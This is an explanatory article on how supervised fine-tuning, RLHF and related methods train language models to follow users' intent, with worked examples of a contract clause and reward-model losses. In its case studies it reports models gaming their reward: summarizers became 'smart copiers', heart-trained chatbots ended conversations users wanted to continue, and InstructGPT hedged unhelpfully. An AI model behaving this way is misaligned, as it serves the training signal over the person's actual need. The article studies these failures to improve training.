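# How reinforcement learning from human feedback helps fine-tuned language models follow what users intend

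## What it means for a language model to follow a user's intent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, when the model already writes fluently and, usually, replies to questions. Such a model can follow many instructions and still miss what the person wanted. RLHF is meant to make this happen less often, as is direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that learns from the same kind of judgement.

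### Predicting text and doing what someone asks

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces sentences. A base model has been trained only to predict tokens this way, on vast amounts of text, mostly from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a user asking for the capital of France. A base model may respond with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, while a model trained to follow instructions would reply that the capital of France is Paris.

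When the base model follows a question about a capital city with another question, it is doing what it was trained to do, because web pages are full of quizzes and another question is a likely next line. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, was in effect guessing how a text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this training objective "misaligned" because predicting the text of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They add that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent.

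Missing knowledge is not the main reason a language model fails to follow a user's intent. People learned to get good answers from GPT-3 by writing prompts that looked like the beginning of a suitable document. Ouyang and colleagues give a sample prompt for getting a simple summary. The user writes "My second grader asked me what this passage means", pastes the passage, and then starts a sentence about having rephrased it in plain terms, so that the most likely continuation is the summary. Users of an early InstructGPT model could just write "Summarize this for a second-grade student". In OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike describe the new training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. On this view, fine-tuning mostly reduces the work users have to do to get help.

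### Explicit and implicit intent

User intent is what a person wants from a request, including what the person leaves unsaid. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit intent. Explicit intent is the instruction and any constraint attached to it, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Implicit intent includes staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful text. Nearly all users want a model not to make things up, for example, though they rarely say so in a request.

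OpenAI's guidance to labellers, the people it paid to write and judge answers, extends implicit intent much further. A helpful output answers the question the user "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". It does not take "football" to mean the American game. If the user wants a polite reply to an email, it does not invent a prior engagement as an excuse. Implicit intent therefore also includes the purpose behind a request and any limits that the user would have stated if they had thought someone might overstep them.

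Harmlessness fits badly on the list, because a person who asks for an insulting poem wants one. If the model should hold back, the reason is other people's interests or the developer's rules. Ouyang and colleagues faced this conflict when they instructed their labellers. They had them prioritize helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. It is clearer to use "user intent" only for what the person making the request wants, and to treat the limits that others place on it separately.

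Developers still distinguish the wording of an instruction from the intent behind it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says the assistant should respect both. It gives the example of a user who writes "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. OpenAI classes this as misunderstanding the task, which it distinguishes from errors of execution, where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake, such as getting a medication dose wrong. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness is neither "naive instruction-following" nor "pleasing the user". The second warning matters for RLHF because it trains models on what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that serve them poorly.

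From here on, "intent understanding" means how reliably a model's answers fit the user's intent, whatever happens inside the model. Ouyang and colleagues treated honesty similarly. Testing it would have required comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, but they regarded the model as a "big black box", so they measured whether the statements were true instead. Defining intent understanding by behaviour makes OpenAI's distinction between misunderstanding and faulty execution hard to apply, because an observer often sees only an answer that doesn't fit.

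### One request, three responses

Suppose someone pastes in a clause from a service contract and writes, "Explain this, I'm signing tomorrow." The clause renews the contract for another year unless the customer gives written notice at least ninety days before the term ends. Here are three possible responses.

- Response A restates the clause in legal terms: the agreement shall renew for successive twelve-month terms absent timely written notice of non-renewal.
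- Response B explains in plain words that the contract carries on by itself, and flags the risky term: a customer who wants to leave must cancel in writing three months early or pay for another year.
- Response C advises the user to read every contract carefully and to consider consulting a lawyer before signing.

The explicit instruction is two words long, and most of the useful information is in the other half of the message, which isn't an instruction. "I'm signing tomorrow" suggests that the user has a decision to make and very little time, and probably doesn't draft contracts for a living. The notice period matters more to this user than a complete paraphrase. Response A arguably explains the clause, but only barely. Response C addresses the signing but ignores the clause, while Response B addresses both.

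But B is better only if it is correct. If B wrongly gave the notice period as thirty days, it would mislead someone about to be bound by that term, and A would have been safer to read. The labelling guidance that Ouyang and colleagues wrote for their final evaluations allows a much more helpful output to rank above a slightly more truthful one, except in high-stakes fields, which they say include legal advice.

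However carefully B is written, the user might be a paralegal checking the wording, in which case A is closer to what they want. A labeller who sees only the message must guess, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller's reading could differ from what the user meant. Their labellers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. They were also told to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, so the data is presumably sparsest where intent is hardest to infer.

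### The basic terms and the training sequence

The *prompt* is the text the model receives, here the clause and the sentence after it, and the *response* is the text the model produces. A *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model under training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The probability of response y given prompt x is usually written π(y | x).

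A next-word predictor is already a policy in this sense. The probability it assigns to response B is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive token of B. Responses A, B and C therefore all have some probability before fine-tuning. So does a continuation that adds the next clause of the contract, and a base model may well favour it. Fine-tuning moves probability from some of these texts to others.

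A *demonstration* is an example response that a person writes for the model to imitate. For the contract prompt, a labeller might write something like B. A *comparison* is a record that someone preferred one response to another for the same prompt, such as B over A. A *reward* is a number, written r(x, y), that scores a response, where higher is better. Nobody has a formula for how well an explanation suits a person who is signing tomorrow, so in RLHF the number comes from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from comparisons how to score responses.

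Training then has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate demonstrations through the same next-token prediction as before, but on text chosen to show good answers. Next, labellers compare several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to predict which one a labeller would prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses and the reward model scores them, so labellers do not have to read each one. An algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO) in InstructGPT's case, adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

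DPO, introduced in 2023, replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning with a single stage of training directly on the comparisons. It still normally starts from an SFT model.

### From simulated robots to written instructions

Researchers were training machines on human ratings well before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. Today's methods grew out of work by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who used video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They started from the problem that many goals are hard to write down as a reward. For example, it is hard to define a properly scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensors, and a rough formula can lead to behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people want. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task, and few people can show a robot with a nonhuman body how to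 move its joints.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a person watched two clips of a robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn a higher predicted reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright. The method suits tasks where people can "recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Similarly, a customer who asks a language model about a contract can tell which of two answers is more useful without being able to write either.

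Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended reinforcement learning from human feedback to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four texts. For stylistic tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully or with vivid description, training on 5,000 of these choices was enough for people to prefer the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

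Training worked less well for summarization. After 60,000 choices by labellers, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. The models learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, which was narrower than what the researchers intended.

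Both projects trained a model for one narrow task at a time. In 2022, OpenAI instead trained InstructGPT to handle whatever requests customers typed into its test interface, with about 40 contractors writing and comparing answers. Nearly half of the requests were for a piece of writing, and the rest included questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and by the time OpenAI announced the model in January 2022, it had become the default on the company's programming interface. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, using the same training methods with small changes to data collection.

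RLHF has since become one of several components of training. Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program determines the reward by checking, for instance, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers now use a growing share of their computing power for this newer kind, but it works only where a program can test correctness. No program can check whether an explanation of a renewal clause suits the person who has to sign it, so a person, or a model trained to judge as people do, still has to decide which answer is better for requests like that.

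## What supervised fine-tuning supplies and what it leaves undone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model's answers good enough for people to usefully compare them. The method is simple and requires few resources, and some researchers have argued that fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen set of examples achieves most of what RLHF is supposed to do.

### The loss and one training step

For a prompt x and a demonstration consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of each demonstration token, added up:

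L(θ) = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The sum equals −log π(y | x), so lowering the loss makes the labeller's exact response more probable.

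Suppose a labeller has answered the contract prompt with something like response B, including the words "at least ninety days". In a training step, the model receives the prompt and the demonstration together and computes, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. After "at least" it might give 60% to "ninety", 30% to "90" and 5% to "thirty". The labeller wrote "ninety", so this position adds about 0.51 to the loss. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Tie (2025), in *Large Language Models Post-training*, writes this update as θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the loss over a batch of demonstrations, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch.

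At each position, the gradient raises the score of the labeller's token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. In the example, it pushes "90" down six times as hard as "thirty". Nothing in the demonstration indicates that "90" is correct or that "thirty" could leave the user paying for an extra year.

### SFT's three jobs in RLHF

SFT supplies the starting policy for reinforcement learning, which trains on responses that the policy itself generates. If a base model nearly always continues the contract with another clause, it will hardly ever produce anything like response B, and even a perfect reward cannot reinforce a response that never appears. After SFT, explanations appear often enough for the reward to separate good ones from poor ones. SFT models also generated most of the responses that InstructGPT's labellers compared, so they largely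 determined which kinds of answer the reward model learned to tell apart.

A frozen copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference model, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from it. The demonstrations therefore keep influencing the model after SFT, because the labellers' way of answering becomes the default and the policy is penalised for departing from it.

SFT also provides initial weights for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the final layer, which produces the scores for the next token, and trained the rest to output a single number. The reward model can build on what the network learned about instructions and answers, and doesn't have to learn language from comparisons. The three jobs can use different checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

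Reinforcement learning can work without SFT in some fields. Tie describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a break with the usual reliance on SFT. But it learned from problems with checkable answers, and a base model can already solve some of those problems. A base model is much less likely to produce a considerate explanation of a renewal clause by chance.

### What InstructGPT's loss curve revealed

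For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers had to write the earliest prompts themselves because GPT-3's users seldom phrased requests as instructions. Training ran for 16 epochs, though the model began overfitting after one, when training would normally stop. Its validation loss, measured on demonstrations kept out of training, got worse, but people's ratings of its answers and its scores from the reward model kept improving. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score, so the human comparisons used to train the reward model were already influencing the SFT stage.

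Validation loss on demonstrations is a poor measure of how well a model follows users' intent because it depends on the probability of one labeller's exact wording, while a person rating an answer judges whether it is useful. There are many useful ways to explain a renewal clause, but repeated passes over the same demonstrations probably concentrate the model's probability on fewer phrasings. A held-out demonstration with different phrasing then becomes very improbable and adds heavily to the loss, even if the model's answers have improved.

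Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the same mismatch in *LIMA*. As they trained their model, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange got worse, while ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers went up. They chose a checkpoint by hand, using 50 prompts set aside for the purpose.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that validation loss helped predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning after SFT. Training for more epochs steadily improved performance straight after SFT but could reduce those later gains, and the model with the best score after SFT was usually not the best after reinforcement learning. A developer who picks an SFT model on ratings alone may therefore pick a poor starting point for RLHF.

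The choice of prompts also matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two compilations of public language-processing tasks. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Classification and question answering are common in such compilations but made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

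### What a demonstration leaves out

Training on a labeller's response B makes B more probable. It doesn't teach the model whether the legal paraphrase is a tolerable second best, whether the advice to see a lawyer is even worse, or how much any shortcoming matters. The notice period is one or two tokens among perhaps a hundred, and the loss gives the opening pleasantry just as much weight. A comparison of B with A would at least record which is better.

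The model also learns little from demonstrations about how to recover from its own mistakes. During SFT, it predicts each token from the labeller's preceding text, but in use it continues text it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the model has written "thirty days", the most likely continuation goes on about the thirty days, and the demonstrations contain few examples of noticing and correcting such an error. Labellers could write answers that include a mistake and then correct it, but they would have to guess which mistakes the model tends to make. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses, so the reward applies to the mistakes it actually makes.

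Finally, supervised fine-tuning requires someone who can write the demonstration. This limitation led Christiano and colleagues to use comparisons, and it applies to a difficult contract as much as to a robot's backflip.

### The case for stopping at SFT

Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis". If it is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

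The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from online forums and how-to guides, selected for quality and variety, and the researchers wrote most of the others. Fine-tuning took fewer than 500 steps, with 32 examples per batch for 15 epochs. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

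Further tests on a smaller model suggested that variety and quality matter more than quantity. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the grades ChatGPT gave the model's replies by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source made no difference. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse, so they more likely brought out an ability it already had.

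Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no training. Their method, URIAL, places a prompt of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question, containing general instructions and three carefully styled example answers. On their test, for which GPT-4 did most of the grading, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for the developer's own SFT version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.74, compared with 4.67 for the version that Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF.

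Lin and colleagues also examined what fine-tuning had changed by taking answers from a fine-tuned Llama-2 model and checking, token by token, what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same token in 77.7% of positions, and the token was among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that shifted mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". Fine-tuning can also introduce factual errors. When asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it had, while the SFT version answered that it had not.

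### How the case has held up

The token counts are weaker evidence than they look. At every position, the base model received the fine-tuned model's answer up to that point, so it was continuing text that was already going in the right direction. A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is good. For example, changing one token can turn "ninety days" into "thirty days".

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, an established test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of 10. The two older models on which URIAL had done well, Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, still came close to their fine-tuned counterparts. The gap was larger for stronger models. GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the fine-tuned GPT-4, and Llama-3-70B scored 6.40,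 against 8.74 for its fine-tuned version. Much of the gap came from the second question of each conversation, where GPT-4's base model dropped to 5.04.

The released models had been through far more than SFT, so these gaps do not isolate what SFT adds. To address this, Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples. With high-quality examples, the two performed almost equally well on the first question, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. The examples contributed more than style. When the researchers paired each example question with the answer to a different one, scores fell sharply, in one case from 7.81 to 2.13.

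LIMA's evaluation method also has problems. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of test problems right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time. This preference for chatty wrong answers is troubling, and it is also a warning for RLHF, which trains on preferences. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning kept improving with more examples.

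A restated version of the hypothesis has held up better. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how many bits of compressed examples, prompts or weight changes must be added to a model for it to reach a given score. For Olmo 3 32B, an open model, 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, were enough to reach 72.2% on the same kind of mathematics problems, on which no untuned model in the study scored above 29.6%. Reaching the best scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, took a little over a megabyte. That is tiny next to the terabytes of pretraining data, but far more than three examples in a prompt. IFEval checks only what a program can verify, such as a word limit, so it covers explicit intent and leaves out most of what users don't say.

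The emphasis on quality has held up too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) reports a recurring finding that small, curated datasets match or beat large, weakly filtered ones. But even if a model needs little information from fine-tuning, demonstrations may not supply all of it. LIMA was weakest where it had to infer what a user wanted. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the user's bad intentions were only implied, as when someone asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet. LIMA did beat DaVinci003, but the two had different base models, so the result doesn't show that preference comparisons add little. When Ouyang and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF on the same base models, labellers preferred the RLHF versions.

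### Vela: fine-tuning on what users did

In *Vela*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of what people want in their behaviour. They took the records of 100,000 users of a social media platform, including searches, purchases and posts, and split them into an earlier part shown to the model and a later part hidden from it. The model had to answer questions such as which products a user would buy next, or explain a later purchase from the earlier records. A very large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, wrote the answers for SFT. Training a much smaller Qwen model on about 75,000 of these answers raised its score on VelaBench, a set of 982 similar tasks about other users, from 51.5 to 63.0.

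Xiao and colleagues then ran the same reinforcement learning from two starting points. The model reached 66.2 when it started from an SFT checkpoint trained on 18,800 of the answers, and 58.5 when it started from the unmodified small Qwen model. The second score was lower than the SFT checkpoint's score before any reinforcement learning. A second test, on summarizing users' interests, showed the same pattern, with 37.6 from the SFT checkpoint and 29.9 from the unmodified model.

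This fits the idea that reinforcement learning depends on the answers a policy can already produce, but the evidence is narrow. It comes from one platform and one small model, which was not a base model in the sense used here because it could already follow instructions and solve hard mathematics problems. The experiment therefore tested an extra round of specialized SFT. Much of the benefit may also have come from copying a stronger model. With 4,700 answers from the large model, the small one rose to 59.2 on VelaBench, but with 9,375 of its own answers it gained only 2.0 points.

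The large model also supplied rewards during reinforcement learning and graded many of the test answers, so some of the improvement could reflect that model's scoring tendencies. On a test that used a fixed rule to check predictions against real purchases, SFT on the full set of answers added only 0.2 points. The rewards came from recorded behaviour and scoring guides rather than human comparisons, so the result does not carry over directly to RLHF. What people do next is also an imperfect guide to what they want from a request. For example, the person with the contract may well sign it without having understood the renewal clause.

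## How people's comparisons become a reward for serving intent

How closely a reward model's scores follow users' intent depends on what the labellers could see and on what the developer told them to look for.

### From a ranking to pairs

InstructGPT's labellers judged the responses to each prompt in two steps. They first rated each response on its own from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the correct instruction. Then they saw all four to nine responses together and ranked them from best to worst, with ties where two were about equally good. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer as best they could what the prompt's writer wanted. The labellers generally skipped prompts that were very unclear or needed expertise they didn't have.

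Only the order of a labeller's ratings matters for training the reward model. Giving response B a 7 and response A a 2 produces the same comparison as giving them a 5 and a 4.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI collected rankings to save time, since sorting nine responses is faster than judging 36 pairs one by one. Its roughly 33,000 prompts for this stage yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped.

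### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

Learning the reward r(x, y) from comparisons requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers B to A depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

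Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to response B, the plain explanation that flags the cancellation deadline, and 0 to response A, the legal paraphrase. The difference is 2 and σ(2) is 0.88, so the reward model predicts that a labeller would choose B 88% of the time.

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. With y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one, this is:

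loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is −log 0.88, or 0.127, if the labeller chose B, and 2.127 if the labeller chose A. Training pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, each in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.12 if the labeller chose B, 0.88 if the labeller chose A, and 0.5 when the two scores are equal, so comparisons that the model already predicts well barely change it.

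Response C, the advice to see a lawyer, has a score of −1. If the labeller ranks the three responses B, A, C, the ranking gives three losses: 0.127 for B over A, 0.313 for A over C and 0.049 for B over C. The loss for the whole prompt is their average, 0.163.

Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling the pairs into one large dataset, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass because the pairs overlap. When a labeller ranks nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data uses the same text for eight separate updates. The researchers then treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The model scores each of the nine responses once, the training program computes the 36 differences between scores, and the averaged loss contributes to one update. This took much less computation and made the model better at predicting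 comparisons outside its training data. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting for more than a prompt with four.

The reward model's scores have no natural zero. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the model's predictions. After training, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Labellers compared only answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't show whether a contract explanation that scores 2 is better than a poem that scores 1.

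### How consistent labellers are

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of its own labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4% for those they had. The drop is small, but all five groups were hired through the same process and followed the same instructions.

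Labellers agree with each other 72.6% of the time, and the reward model predicts their choices with 72.4% accuracy. How much the model could still improve depends on how the labellers' disagreement is spread across pairs. If they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model can beat 72.6%. If they disagree to the same degree on every pair, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual labeller about 84% of the time, so the reward model could still improve a good deal.

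Some of the inconsistency comes from people contradicting their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small, but if people can't reliably repeat their own slight preferences, two strangers are unlikely to agree on them. This kind of noise does little harm to a Bradley–Terry model, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

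Other disagreements have reasons behind them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of responses. They disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers read, differing tastes in length played a part in about two fifths. In about a fifth, the prompt was underspecified and each response fitted a different valid reading. For example, one user had written "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response introduced itself as a database server and listed its strengths, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

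A single score cannot represent such a split. Suppose 73 of 100 labellers prefer B to A. The average loss is lowest when the two scores differ by about 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. That gap is the same whether all 100 lean towards B but sometimes choose A by mistake, or 27 of them prefer A because they have a paralegal in mind. Splits were seldom even visible in InstructGPT's data because, to save money, only one labeller ranked the responses to most prompts.

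Keeping every label does not solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry models on the majority's choice and others on all the individual judgements. Both kinds favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. Reward models that output a range of scores for each response, instead of a single score, were better at telling which pairs people disagreed on. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that the way developers pool judgements determines which readings of a user's prompt the model can learn from.

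### A third party's reading of intent

Labellers can agree perfectly and still misunderstand the user. If the person with the contract is a paralegal, labellers who all prefer B are all wrong. Agreement figures and a reward model's accuracy on new labellers measure how well some labellers' guesses about what the user wants predict other labellers' guesses.

OpenAI's labellers also couldn't see the context in which a prompt was written or where the response would be used, such as inside a customer's own product. Many prompts came from businesses trying things out for their users, and Ouyang and colleagues note that a business and its users may want different things. For instance, a business may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which may not be what they want.

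How much an outsider misses is hard to measure, because it requires the verdict of the person who made the request. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) approximated that verdict by having an AI model play users with particular needs, ask computer-operating agents for help and rate its satisfaction from 1 to 5. Two people then rated the same outcomes from the dialogue, the final answer and the web pages left open. Each person's rating exactly matched the simulated user's only about 37% of the time, and the simulated user's ratings better separated successful results from failures. A simulated user isn't a person, and near misses are common on a five-point scale. But the two raters, like a labeller reading a stranger's prompt, didn't know the user's full need, while the simulated user did.

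The developer's instructions also shape the labellers' guess about what the user wants. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labellers to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites them to substitute their own preferences for the user's. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and they say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labellers'.

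InstructGPT's hedging was one trace of those preferences. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved, though a user asking this presumably wants to hear that the pumpkin bursts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning candour about uncertainty. Labellers then probably favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to score hedging highly.

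### Rewards from users' own reactions

The direct way to close the gap is to have users judge the replies themselves. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this at Meta with the heart emoji that people can attach to the company chatbot's replies. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly associated with people still using the chatbot a week or two later.

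Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would receive one. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, which learns from comparisons, it learns from single replies labelled yes or no. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

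The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward based on annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a heart weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the one trained without the heart reward. The version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

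The same training lowered the helpfulness score by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the third. Replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and the models learned to say goodbye too. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the third version, which sometimes ended conversations that the user was trying to continue. A heart comes from the person whose intent matters, but it shows that a reply pleased them enough to react, which is not what a labeller judges. The customer with the contract might get exactly the explanation they needed and sign without leaving a heart.

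Users' behaviour provides more data than explicit reactions such as dislikes, but it is harder to interpret. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports only 65 dislikes in 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant, but 10,337 cases in which users repeated a question and 4,773 in which they rephrased one. Sharing an answer is ambiguous, because the user may like it or want to complain about it. The researchers also asked 26 language models to judge, from the conversation alone, whether a user had been satisfied. The best model was right 75.3% of the time on a set split evenly between good and bad experiences, but it recognized only 61.5% of the bad ones. A model the researchers trained on user feedback reached 77.2% overall and 72.4% on the bad ones. Disappointment therefore seems hard to detect from a conversation, at least for models. The most common complaint in the data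 was that answers were too long.

Users sometimes say what was wrong with a response. The customer who receives response A may write back, "So when do I have to cancel?" In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use such messages to train the model without a reward model. They show the model the user's next message and recompute the probability of each token in its earlier reply. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the message makes less likely and raises that of tokens it makes more likely. In their example, a user asks for YES or NO only, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and training on the user's complaint makes the extra words less probable.

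Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The eight-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over a rival's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These gains are modest, but the only human labour they required was users' own efforts to get what they had asked for.

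Developers who use such signals in a live product may still give them a secondary role. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose main reward is a preference model, with models of user behaviour as auxiliaries. The paper's reason is that user signals stay noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas a developer can control the quality of preference data.

### Checklists and rubrics

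Neither a comparison nor a heart records why someone liked the response. A checklist, or rubric, states the reasons before anyone scores anything. For the contract prompt, the items might be that the response explains that the contract renews by itself, gives the ninety-day deadline correctly, and makes sense to someone without legal training. The reward is the share of items that the response satisfies, possibly with more weight on the important ones.

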